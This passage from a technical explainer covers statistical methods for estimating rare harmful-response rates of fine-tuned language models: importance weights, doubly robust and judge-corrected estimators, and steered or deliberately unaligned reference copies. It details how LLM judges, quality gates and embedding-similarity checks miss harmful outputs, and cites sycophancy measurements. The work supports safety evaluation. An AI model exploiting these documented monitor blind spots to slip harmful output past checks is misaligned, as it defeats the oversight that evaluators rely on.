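| Diagnostic | Typical value | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ESS | about 50% | at least 30% |
| Pareto k of all the weights | about 0.2 | below 0.7 |
| Average weight | 0.999, with a standard error of 0.01 | within two standard errors of one |
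| Largest weight's share | about 0.2% | below 1% |
| Hits | none | |
| Estimated behaviour rate | 0 | |

The true rate is one in a thousand. Ten thousand responses from the fine-tuned model would contain about ten hits, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000.

The estimator is still unbiased. The missing responses have an average weight of 0.001/10⁻⁹, or one million. One run in 100,000 includes such a response, and its estimate is 1,000,000/10,000 = 100. This is impossible for a probability, but averaging it with the 99,999 runs that give zero produces the correct value, 0.001.

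Only the average weight shows any trace of the problem. It falls short of one by the missing 0.001, but its standard error is ten times that shortfall. The evaluator would need about four million base-model responses to make the shortfall equal to two standard errors, and even then the chance of a hit among them would be only 0.4%. The check takes 4s²/μ² responses to detect a missing probability of μ, while direct sampling has a 95% chance of at least one hit after about 3/μ. For a rate of one in a hundred thousand, with s equal to one, the check takes 40 billion responses and direct sampling takes 300,000.

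Even in a run that large, the shortfall would not show whether the missing responses were harmful. An average error of 0.001 nats in the log weights could also create or hide the shortfall.

A batch with no hits should at least make an evaluator suspicious. The failure is harder to notice if the base model gives harmful answers of a different kind. Suppose it does so 1% of the time, safety training has reduced this to one in 100,000, and all these answers have the same weight of 0.001. The batch then contains about 100 hits. ESS_A is 100, the largest hit has a 1% share, and the estimate is one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%. But the true rate, including the new answer, is about a hundred times higher.

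### Why a batch underestimates the mismatch

The true ESS in this example is 0.1% of the batch rather than 50%, because the missing answer contributes about 1,000 to 1 + χ², the average squared weight. This contribution is so large because the base model rarely gives that answer, which is also why the answer is missing from the batch.

If the fine-tuned model gives a set of responses with probability a and the base model gives them with probability b, they contribute at least a²/b to 1 + χ². The chance that N base-model samples include one of them is about Nb when that product is small. As b falls, the contribution grows and the chance of observing it shrinks. For a = 0.001 and N = 10,000:

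| Base model's probability, b | Contribution to 1 + χ² | Chance of appearing in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.001% |

Estimating 1 + χ² as N/ESS also can never give a value above N, because the ESS is at least 1. In the log-normal case with a variance of 20, the true value is about 485 million, but a batch of 10,000 cannot give an estimate above 10,000. Likewise, the mismatch estimated among the hits cannot exceed the number of hits.

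### A test with real chat prompts

Landesberg and Narayan put several of these diagnostics through a large test with real language models. They took 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models, and collected a response to each from five configurations. The logged data came from Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The four to be evaluated were:

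- the same model and prompt with a different random seed (the clone)
- the same model with a prompt about choosing the best of several parallel universes
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately unhelpful assistant

GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the routine judge. The study compared 13 estimators across five sample sizes and five proportions of GPT-5 labels, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 16,250 runs. One main measure was how often an estimator ranked a pair of configurations correctly.

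For the three configurations that really differed from the logged one, the raw weights had an effective sample size (ESS) below 1%. For the 405B model, the weights spanned about 130 orders of magnitude. Landesberg and Narayan replaced the raw weights with smoother ones based on the judge's score, which raised the ESS above 80%. The weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

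| Configuration | Raw ESS | ESS after smoothing | k implied by the raw tail | Coverage statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.93 | 79.6% |
| Parallel-universes prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 1.8 | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 3.1 | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful assistant | 0.4% | 84.6% | 7.7 | 25.6% |

An ESS calculated after altering the weights is not evidence that the original weights were good. An ESS of 95% means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is roughly the logged model's own average, whichever configuration is being evaluated. Dividing log weights by length has the same effect. Smoothing did cut the root mean squared error by 84%, to about the level of the best methods, presumably because the configurations were similar in quality (the error measure excluded the unhelpful one).

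Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure partly to poor coverage. Take a set of responses that is typical of the evaluated model, with probability a under that model and b under the logged one. They show that the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least

σ · (a/√(bN)) · √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the mismatch within the set and σ is the smallest standard deviation that the score of any one response in the set can have. Their coverage statistic estimates b. It uses the average surprise per token, which is minus the log probability that the evaluated model gives to each token, averaged over the response. The cut-off is the value that 90% of the evaluated model's own responses fall below, and the statistic is the share of logged responses that also fall below it. They advise against relying on weighted logs when this share is under 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting quality differences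 of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

The coverage term, a/√b, explains only part of the loss of precision, however. It is at most 2.1, while the reported factors are 24 to 61 for the three configurations that differed. If those factors are the product of the coverage and mismatch terms, mismatch within the typical set accounts for a factor of 12 to 47.

Faulty scoring also contributed. The clone was identical to the logged model, so its raw ESS should have been 100% and its coverage 90%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest tokenisation mismatches and variation in the hosting service as possible causes, but say they cannot cleanly separate these errors from poor coverage. The implied fitted values of k, 3.1 and 7.7, are also too high. The true k of importance weights cannot be above one, so either the batch is far too small to show the real tail or the probabilities are wrong.

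A separate simulation removed the scoring errors by using exact weights and an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. For medium and large differences between models, coverage fell from over 80% for 25-token responses to under 1% for 400-token responses. The error of the weighted estimate grew 20 to 50 times, to about 0.5, while the error from sampling the evaluated model directly stayed near 0.01. This is fairly strong evidence that long responses cause problems even with perfect scoring.

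In the main experiment, drawing new responses from each configuration and scoring them with the calibrated judge worked best, ranking 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimator, which adds a weighted correction to a predictor, ranked 94.1% correctly, so the weights did not improve the ranking.

All these results are for average quality, not rare events. A few thousand new responses are enough to measure average quality because it depends on everything a model writes, but measuring a rare behaviour by direct sampling can require an impractical number of responses. Poor coverage of the typical output also may not matter for a behaviour that the two models produce in the same way. Conversely, a coverage statistic for the most typical 90% of responses could be excellent even if the base model misses the one response in a thousand that is harmful. The bound is uninformative if the judge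 always gives the same verdict on the same response, because σ is then zero.

### When to reject an estimate

Even together, these readings are not enough to justify accepting an estimate. Suppose a fine-tuned model p produced the weights for a batch of base-model responses. A second fine-tuned model could behave like p 99.9% of the time and otherwise give a harmful answer that the base model almost never gives. Switching to the second model would multiply every weight in the batch by 0.999. ESS, k and the largest share depend only on relative weights, so they would not change, and the average weight would fall by only 0.1%. The two models' behaviour rates would differ by about 0.001. Telling them apart requires evidence from the fine-tuned model itself, such as known examples of its harmful responses or a direct sample.

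The table assumes that a typical error of about 30% is acceptable. For 10%, ESS_A should be at least 100.

| Diagnostic | Reject the estimate if | Why a good reading is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hits | there are none (an estimate of zero is then meaningless) | The hits may be of a kind that the fine-tuned model seldom produces |
| ESS among the hits | it is below about 11 | It can rise when the batch misses the most important response |
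| Pareto k of the hits | it is above 1 − 1/log₁₀(number of hits), or above 0.7 | It describes only the routes to the behaviour that appear in the batch |
| Largest hit's share | it is well above 10% | A missing response has no share |
| Overall ESS | it is below 30% and the estimate is self-normalised | It hardly depends on the harmful responses |
| Average weight | it is more than two standard errors from one | The missing probability may be smaller than the standard error |
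| Growth with N | the estimate jumps, or the variance of the weights keeps rising | The curve stays flat until the first important response appears |

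## Adding a predictor: doubly robust estimators

A weighted estimate misses harmful responses that the base model never gives. Samples from the fine-tuned model may include them, and a developer can usually generate as many samples as the budget allows. Labelling them is often the expensive part, since a reliable label may take an expert's time. The developer may already have trusted labels for thousands of base-model responses, plus a cheap judge that makes mistakes. Several estimators combine the trusted labels with the judge's predictions. Here the trusted labels define A, and the judge only predicts them.

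### Three estimators side by side

Let f(y) be the predictor's output for a response y, either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability. The data are N fresh, unlabelled responses ỹⱼ from the fine-tuned model and n base-model responses yᵢ with trusted labels aᵢ.

| Estimator | Formula | Average result in the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | (1/N) Σ f(ỹⱼ) | 9.4% |
| Prediction-powered | (1/N) Σ f(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [aᵢ − f(yᵢ)] | −36.6% |
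| Doubly robust | (1/N) Σ f(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ[aᵢ − f(yᵢ)] | 1.0% |

The last column is for a judge that flags the complete phishing email, misses the disclaimer with a template, and wrongly flags the harmless advice on spotting phishing. The true rate is 1%. The judge's average is too high because the fine-tuned model gives that advice 9% of the time. The prediction-powered estimate subtracts far too much because the base model gives it 50% of the time. Weighting each error by p/q corrects for this difference between the models.

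*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) first develops the method for labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution and treats distribution shift as an extension, so the prediction-powered result is not a fault of the method as designed. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing versions lack a general strategy for such shifts. When the labels come from another model, the unweighted correction is right only if the predictor's average error is the same for both models.

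The doubly robust form is older. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to data collected under an old decision rule, such as a way of choosing advertisements, to estimate how a new rule would have performed.

### Why the bias is a product

Suppose that the computed weights ŵ may differ from the true weights w. The doubly robust estimate then averages

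E_p[f] + E_q[ŵ(a − f)]

The true rate is E_p[a], which we can write as E_p[f] + E_p[a − f]. The importance-sampling identity turns the last part into an average under q:

μ = E_p[f] + E_q[w(a − f)]

Subtracting gives the bias:

bias = E_q[(ŵ − w)(a − f)]

Each response contributes its weight error times its predictor error to the bias. The bias is therefore zero if the weights are right everywhere or the predictor is. Setting ŵ to 0 in the same formula gives the bias of the predictor alone, and setting it to 1 gives the bias of the prediction-powered estimate.

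Double robustness matters most when nobody knows the probabilities behind the old data. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) applies it to human preference data whose source model may be unknown. Its estimate converges to the truth if either the assumed source model or the preference predictor is correct. By contrast, an evaluator who can score responses under both p and q already has nearly exact weights, so plain weighting has little bias. Its problem is variance, and a predictor helps only if it makes the weighted terms smaller.

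A product of two errors can also be large compared with a rare rate. In the phishing example, weights that are all 10% too high would move the plain weighted estimate from 1% to 1.1%, but the doubly robust estimate would fall to 0.16%, because the 10% error applies to a correction more than eight times the size of the true rate.

### One false alarm in a thousand

Take a behaviour rate of one in a hundred thousand and a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand (its false-positive rate, φ). The judge's average on fine-tuned responses is

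sμ + φ(1 − μ) = 0.000009 + 0.001 ≈ 0.00101

The judge's average is about 100 times the true rate, so the correction has to remove 99% of it. To estimate μ with a typical error of 30%, the correction must be accurate to within 0.000003, or 0.3% of the judge's average.

Even with labelled responses from the fine-tuned model itself, where every weight is one, this takes about 110 million trusted labels to reach the target, because the judge misjudges one response in a thousand and the correction therefore has a variance of about 0.001/n. The judge's average needs at least as many fresh responses. Labelling the fine-tuned model's responses and counting the hits, without a judge, takes only 1.1 million labels.

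If the labels come from the base model, the number needed depends on how that model triggers false alarms. If it triggers them as often as the fine-tuned model and in the same ways, the estimate again needs 110 million labels. If it triggers them twenty times as often, with no mismatch, the estimate needs about 5.6 million. Plain weighting needed about 28,000 in the earlier case with r at 2% and a mismatch of 50, so adding this judge would make a usable estimate infeasible.

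With labels from p and unlimited fresh responses, the predictor reduces the variance only if it makes fewer errors than there are harmful responses, which comes to

φ < sμ

Here the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below nine in a million. A judge that is 99.9% accurate is wrong a hundred times for every harmful response.

A tuned version of the method multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance, so that using the judge doesn't make the estimate worse. Using the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the best λ in this example is about 0.009, which cuts the variance by at most 0.8% compared with ignoring the judge.

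Small scoring errors also become serious. If an error of 0.01 nats over a whole response made the weights 1% too high, it would add another 0.00001 to the amount subtracted and reduce the estimate to zero. The same error would change the plain weighted estimate by 1%.

### Labelling every flagged response

Checking the flagged responses directly takes much less labelling than inferring the number of false alarms from a separate sample, as the estimator does. In 1.2 million fresh responses, the judge would flag about 1,250, of which about 11 would be harmful. Trusted labels for those 1,250 would remove all the false alarms and give the rate of harmful responses that the judge catches to within about 30%.

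The result is sμ, the rate of harmful responses that the judge catches, which underestimates the behaviour rate. The method reduces the number of labels needed, but the developer still has to generate over a million responses.

Unflagged harmful responses remain. In the example they occur once in a million fine-tuned responses, so finding even one by labelling unflagged responses at random would take about a million labels on average. The base-model pool can supply examples more cheaply:

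μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(ỹⱼ)a(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢaᵢ[1 − f(yᵢ)]

With a yes-or-no judge and exact weights, this estimate is unbiased. The fresh responses give the rate of harmful responses that the judge catches, and the base-model responses give the rate of those it misses. The second rate is an ordinary weighted estimate for a narrower behaviour, so all the coverage problems still apply to it.

Suppose the judge also misses 10% of the base model's harmful responses, and the mismatch among the missed ones is again 50. About 25,500 labelled base responses would then reduce the typical error in estimating the missed part to about the size of that part, or 10% of μ. Using these labels together with the 1.2 million fresh responses gives an overall error of about 29%. The same labels without the judge or the fresh responses would give about 32%, so adding them improves precision only slightly.

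The better reason to combine the two is that fresh responses can reveal a kind of harm that the base model doesn't produce. In the earlier example, weighted estimates missed a new harmful answer that fine-tuning had created. A judge that recognises the answer would flag it in the fresh responses. But a judge developed on older models' failures may miss it because those models, like the base model, didn't produce it, and then neither part of the estimate would include it.

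Misses can also be much more common than 10%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality gate of a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review. The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations, but the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, so labelling only the flagged conversations would have left all 100 unlabelled.

This was partly because the gate did not use the judge's notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and fixed assertions. An evaluator should therefore measure the sensitivity of the final flag, since the judge's notes may describe problems that the flag does not record.

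### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach is to measure how often the judge is wrong and solve for the true rate. If μ_f is the share of responses flagged, then μ_f = sμ + φ(1 − μ), and rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

μ̂ = (μ_f − φ)/(s − φ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator for language-model judges. It works well when the behaviour is common and the judge is reasonably good, but when the behaviour is rare, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

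In the running example the flagged share is 0.001009. If a calibration study estimates the false-alarm rate φ as 0.00099 instead of 0.001, the estimated rate of the behaviour is 21 in a million, about twice the true rate. If the study estimates φ as 0.00101, the estimated rate is negative. A sample of 10,000 labelled harmless responses would contain about ten false alarms, and the resulting uncertainty in φ would give the estimated rate a standard error 35 times the true rate. Reducing that standard error to 30% of the true rate would take nearly 140 million harmless responses. Errors in sensitivity matter far less: using 0.8 instead of 0.9 would raise the estimated rate by only about 12%.

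*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, uses a classifier to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar. The classifier correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which implies a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study therefore sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs. But with three errors in 94, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, so a corrected estimate of zero is weak evidence that something is rare.

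If the judge flags nothing, the correction cannot recover the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent, where the flagged rate was zero and would stay zero when multiplied by any correction factor.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered estimates have a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples. In this example the variance is about a fifth smaller, which does not make up for having a hundred times too few labels.

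For a rare behaviour, the ratio of φ to μ is a more useful check on a corrected estimate than J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting the estimate. The correction divides by J, so a low J makes it unstable. But the judge in the running example has a J of 0.899, which is very good, and the correction still fails.

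Fiedler's warning about reusing calibration applies here because the trusted labels come from the base model. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a Gemma judge had a J of 0.53 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for those from Gemma 3. For one subject, applying one model's error rates to another produced a confident comparison in the wrong direction.

Once trusted labels have removed the false alarms, the formula reduces to dividing the confirmed rate by the judge's sensitivity, s, which is much more stable. This must still be the sensitivity on the fine-tuned model's harmful responses. If the judge catches 90% of the base model's harmful responses but only 30% of the fine-tuned model's, using the base model's sensitivity gives a third of the true rate. Reweighting the base model's harmful responses can adjust s, but only if they include the kinds that the fine-tuned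 model produces.

### OTROPE and weights from embeddings

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, show formally how doubly robust estimates fail when the models overlap little. Suppose that the average weight in the batch is at most α, that the predictor alone is wrong by at least b, and that no label differs from its prediction by more than C. The correction can then be no larger than Cα, so

error of the doubly robust estimate ≥ b − Cα

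If each of the first two conditions holds with probability at least 1 − d, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2d. The bound means that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction nearly disappears and the predictor's error remains. The proposition also shows that the variance can be large, but this result requires every label to exceed its prediction by some minimum amount, which is impossible for a judge that is usually right.

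In simulations with 1,000 labelled examples, the bound was negative, and therefore uninformative, for the two smallest differences between the distributions. For the next smallest difference, it guaranteed an error of at least 5.0, and the smallest error in the relevant runs was 6.1. The bound is also usually uninformative for a rare behaviour. With yes-or-no labels and the judge above, b is about 0.001, so the average weight would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to be informative. But the underlying problem can occur even when the average weight is normal, because the correction uses only responses that the judge got wrong, and if the base batch contains no example of some kind of judge error, the correction for it is zero.

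Xiang and colleagues replace the likelihood ratios with weights based on meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts should have vectors close together. The method then chooses non-negative weights for the labelled responses, adding up to one, that bring their weighted distribution as close as possible to that of the fresh responses. Closeness here is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The estimate is

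μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(ỹⱼ) + Σ wᵢ*[aᵢ − f(yᵢ)]

Since the weights can take any values that add up to one, the optimal plan moves each fresh response's share to the nearest labelled response. Each weight wᵢ* is therefore the fraction of fresh responses for which yᵢ is the nearest neighbour, apart from smoothing added to make the calculation easier. The method in effect assumes that the predictor makes the same error on a fresh response as on the most similar labelled one. It needs no token probabilities, so it also works with services that return only text.

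The tests on real data estimated how often people preferred a model's answer to an opponent's. The labelled responses came from Koala-13B, an early open chat model, on Chatbot Arena, and from a Llama model and two Qwen models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. The predictor combined five small judge models. The table gives the average absolute error over ten runs.

| | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | Claude and human answers (RewardBench 2) |
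|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.755 | 0.607 | 0.843 | 0.870 |
| Weighted only | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.164 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, and the correction clearly contributed. For the mixed Claude and human answers, the same predictor without a correction had an error of 0.256. The comparison with doubly robust estimation is less informative for an evaluator who can compute p(y) and q(y), because Xiang and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and estimated the ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish the models' responses.

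The results also depended on the embedding. Reducing it from 128 dimensions to 64 raised OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, close to the other methods' errors. On RewardBench 2, fresh responses were nearly six times as far from the labelled ones as from each other, which probably explains some of the larger errors there.

None of these win rates measures a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurred once in a hundred thousand responses, the smallest error in the table, 0.010, would be a thousand times its rate. The tests used up to 1,600 labelled responses, and at that size each response has an average weight of about 0.0006. One harmful response with that weight that the predictor missed would raise the estimate by more than 60 times the true rate.

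### When a few words make the difference

OTROPE's guarantee requires the predictor's error to vary smoothly with the embedding, changing by at most L times the distance between two vectors, for some fixed L. This is plausible for win rates, where similar answers tend to get similar reactions. It is much less plausible when a few words make a response harmful. In an example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a coding model fails if it writes a plain equality test whose running time can leak information, and the rest of the program may be identical to a safe version.

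Embeddings can place such pairs very close together. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that used embedding similarity to detect changes in meaning. The check caught none of 56 harmful edits. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, while some faithful rewrites scored as low as 0.87. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating one of two near-identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

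The smoothness assumption, however, concerns the judge's errors, not harm itself. If the judge correctly flags "administer" and passes "withhold", its error is zero on both, so their closeness doesn't matter. But if the judge misses the harmful version, a fresh response with the same mistake is likely to have a harmless labelled response as its nearest neighbour, and its correction will be zero.

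A finite L may still exist in such cases, but it gives a useless guarantee. Unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 0.28 apart. If the judge's error changes from 0 to 1 over that distance, L is at least 3.6. The guarantee bounds the error from imperfect matching by L times the Wasserstein distance, so keeping that bound below 0.000003 would require fresh and labelled responses to be less than one millionth apart on average.

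More labelled data would hardly help. Part of the error bound falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective dimension of the embeddings. Xiang and colleagues estimate d at 24 to 29 for their data, so halving that part of the bound would take at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels.

Better embeddings could make the smoothness assumption more reasonable. When word overlap was equal, Frias's two best encoders gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs of each kind. Smoothness is also more believable for behaviours that change the whole response, such as complying with a request that the model normally refuses. For wrong doses, insecure lines of code or missing negations, an evaluator should assume that smoothness fails unless tests on matched pairs show otherwise.

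### Token-by-token corrections and cross-fitting

The estimators so far correct each response as a whole. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that makes a correction at every step. For text, let hₜ be the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the fine-tuned model's finished response will be harmful. Let h̄ₜ be the average of hₜ over the fine-tuned model's choices for token t, and Wₜ the product of the first t token ratios. The estimate from one base-model response of T tokens is

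h̄₁ + Σ Wₜ(h̄ₜ₊₁ − hₜ) + W_T(a − h_T), with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1

A prediction error early in the response gets a weight based on only a few tokens, so it adds less noise. With a perfect predictor, every correction is zero and each response gives exactly μ. But any error at the end still gets the full weight, and computing h̄ₜ exactly requires a prediction for every possible next token. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) reduces the variance further by normalising the weights and blending in predictions from a model, though both changes add some bias. Neither approach creates examples of behaviour that the base samples lack.

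All these methods need a predictor that has not learned from the labels used to correct it. A flexible predictor can fit its own training labels almost perfectly, so errors measured on those labels would be close to zero and would correct almost nothing. Dudík and colleagues therefore assume a separate set of data for fitting. Cross-fitting instead uses every label for both fitting and correction. It splits the labelled responses into, say, five groups and measures the errors on each group with a predictor trained on the other four. Responses to the same prompt should stay in one group, because otherwise a predictor could train on near-duplicates of the responses it is tested on. With ten harmful responses in total, each predictor would train on only about eight, so it may be very poor.

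### Choosing between the predictor, the correction and neither

The predictor alone is enough when its errors are small compared with μ. For instance, a program may be able to check exactly whether generated code calls a banned function. A modest false-positive rate also matters little when the behaviour is common, because one false alarm in a thousand barely changes a rate of 10%. Landesberg and Narayan found that a doubly robust estimator of average quality did not improve on a calibrated predictor.

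They recommend labelling a small sample of each model's own responses to check that the predictor's average error is zero. In their experiment, this check found an average error of 0.31 for the deliberately unhelpful assistant. The check can't show that a predictor is accurate enough for a rare behaviour, because 500 labels with no missed harmful response are still consistent with a miss rate of 0.6%, which is 600 times a behaviour rate of one in 100,000.

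The correction is worth using when it is feasible to draw at least ten or so harmful responses from the fine-tuned model, which takes about 10/μ draws, and the budget covers labels for everything the judge flags. The base-model pool should then be used only for harmful responses the judge misses, with the effective sample size calculated on them alone. The full doubly robust formula makes sense if the judge's false-positive rate is well below μ, or if the behaviour is common enough that the correction is small.

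If the fine-tuned model gives a harmful response once in a billion draws, an evaluator would need about ten billion draws to get ten of them. A much smaller fresh sample would probably contain none, and the judge's average would then measure only its false alarms. Plain weighting of the labelled base responses is better in that case, provided that the base model covers the behaviour. If it doesn't, and the fine-tuned model is harmful too rarely to supply examples, a predictor can't make up for the missing examples, and the evaluator needs samples from a different reference model.

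## Choosing a closer reference model when base samples fail

The best possible reference model would give only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the fine-tuned model. In the phishing example, it would write complete emails 40% of the time and disclaimers with templates 60% of the time. Every response would have a weight of 0.01, so a single draw would give the true rate. Nobody can build this model without already knowing μ, because it multiplies the probability of each harmful response by 1/μ. Practical methods try to approximate it, and most start from the fine-tuned model instead of the base model, since a lightly altered copy is likely to give harmful responses in much the same words as the original.

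### Adding responses from the fine-tuned model

The simplest repair keeps the base model and adds some responses from p. For each draw, the evaluator chooses p with probability α and q otherwise, then generates the whole response from the chosen model. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Its distribution and weights are

m(y) = α·p(y) + (1 − α)·q(y)

w(y) = p(y)/m(y) ≤ 1/α

The cap holds because m(y) is never less than α·p(y). If α is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, however badly the base model covers the behaviour. The denominator must include both models' probabilities for every response, whichever model generated it, because weighting the base model's responses by p/q as before would bring back the huge weights.

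Sampling from the mixture never takes more than 1/α times as many responses as direct sampling, because the average of w² · 1_A is at most μ/α. The mixture also adds little variance when the base model already works well as the reference. In the phishing example, drawing 10% of responses from p raises the relative variance for one response from 9 to 9.9.

In the earlier failure that passed the checks, a batch of 10,000 base-model responses had one chance in 100,000 of including the new harmful answer. If p supplies a tenth of the batch, that chance rises to 63%. Each such answer has a weight of 10, so one occurrence gives the correct estimate of 0.001. But a missed route is no easier to find with the mixture than with direct sampling. If the route has a rate of one in 100,000 under p, one hit takes a million draws from the mixture on average.

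Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the formula for any number of reference models:

w(y) = p(y) / [α₁q₁(y) + α₂q₂(y) + … ]

When samples come from several models, each response needs good coverage from only one of those models. A useless model that supplies 10% of the samples wastes only about a tenth of them. An evaluator can therefore combine old base-model responses with fresh ones from p and from an altered copy of p, as long as they compute every response's probability under every model.

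Another kind of mixture blends the two models at each token, giving the next token probability α·p + (1 − α)·q. This also guarantees support, but the cap of 1/α now applies to each token's ratio, so the cap on the weight of a whole T-token response is α^(−T). With 500 tokens and α at 90%, this is about 8 × 10²². Lowering it to 10 would require raising α to 99.5%, which leaves little room to make the behaviour more common. Most weights will be far below the cap, but for long responses the cap is too high to be useful.

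### Steering a copy of the fine-tuned model

Angell and colleagues build their reference model by steering a copy of p, which means shifting its internal activations while it runs. Steering requires no training, and a larger shift makes the copy misbehave more often. They then bring the copy closer to p in two ways. One blends it with p at every token, as above. The other generates the first m tokens with the steered copy and the rest with p.

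Switching helps because the token ratios after the switch equal one, so the weight is a product over only the first m tokens. With the earlier chi-squared divergence of 0.02 per token, 1 + χ² is about 20,000 for 500 tokens but 1.5 for 20 tokens. However, p may go back to refusing after the switch, which makes harmful responses less common in the sample.

The method therefore has three settings: the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. Choosing the settings that produce the most harm would be a mistake, as two invented copies for the phishing example show.

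| Reference model | Complete emails | Templates | exp(KL(p_A‖q)) | Responses needed for a 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 4% | 7.3 | 100 |
| Strongly steered copy | 50% | 5% | 4.1 | 72 |
| Mildly steered copy | 15% | 20% | 2.9 | 21 |

The strongly steered copy misbehaves in 55% of its responses and the mildly steered copy in 35%. The estimate still takes less than a third as many samples with the mild copy, because it writes more of the templates that make up most of the fine-tuned model's harmful output.

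Angell and colleagues choose the settings by the cross-entropy method, which minimises KL(p_A‖q). This is the same quantity that sets the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare behaviours. Minimising it means finding the settings that give the highest average log-probability to p's own harmful responses. Since those are too rare to collect, the method draws k pilot responses under randomly chosen settings and reweights the harmful ones:

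loss(φ) = −(1/k) Σ wᵢaᵢ ln q_φ(yᵢ)

Here φ stands for the three settings. Comparing many candidates takes no further sampling, because each one only has to score the pilot responses. But a route to the behaviour that never appears in the pilot adds nothing to the loss, so the method may choose a copy that hardly ever takes that route.

For the main test, they used a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests to choose one group of settings for each of the five models in the first section's table. They then compared estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses per request with direct estimates from 10,000, and most agreed well. In a separate comparison with several steering strengths, using 500 responses per request, the selected reference model had the lowest mean squared error for every model.

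They also estimated rates of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The saving in computing time is smaller if the selected settings blend the models, because both models must then run at each blended token.

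This is good evidence for rates down to about one in ten thousand, the lowest that 10,000 direct samples can register. The comparison left out every request with no direct hits. According to the counts in the first section, that removed 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4, the models for which a rare-event method would be most useful.

Leaving out those requests also distorts the comparison near the limit. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a hit in 10,000 draws. If it does, its direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, so a correct reweighted estimate would wrongly appear too low.

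Some published estimates are too low for the test to check. For one request, the estimated rate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², but ten thousand direct samples without a hit would be consistent with a rate 60 million times higher. The estimate mainly means that Phi-4 would almost never write the particular harmful responses that the steered copy wrote, though it could still give other harmful answers.

### Training a copy to show the behaviour

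Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of p until the behaviour is common in its responses, while a penalty keeps it close to p:

1. Draw a batch of 128 responses from the current copy.
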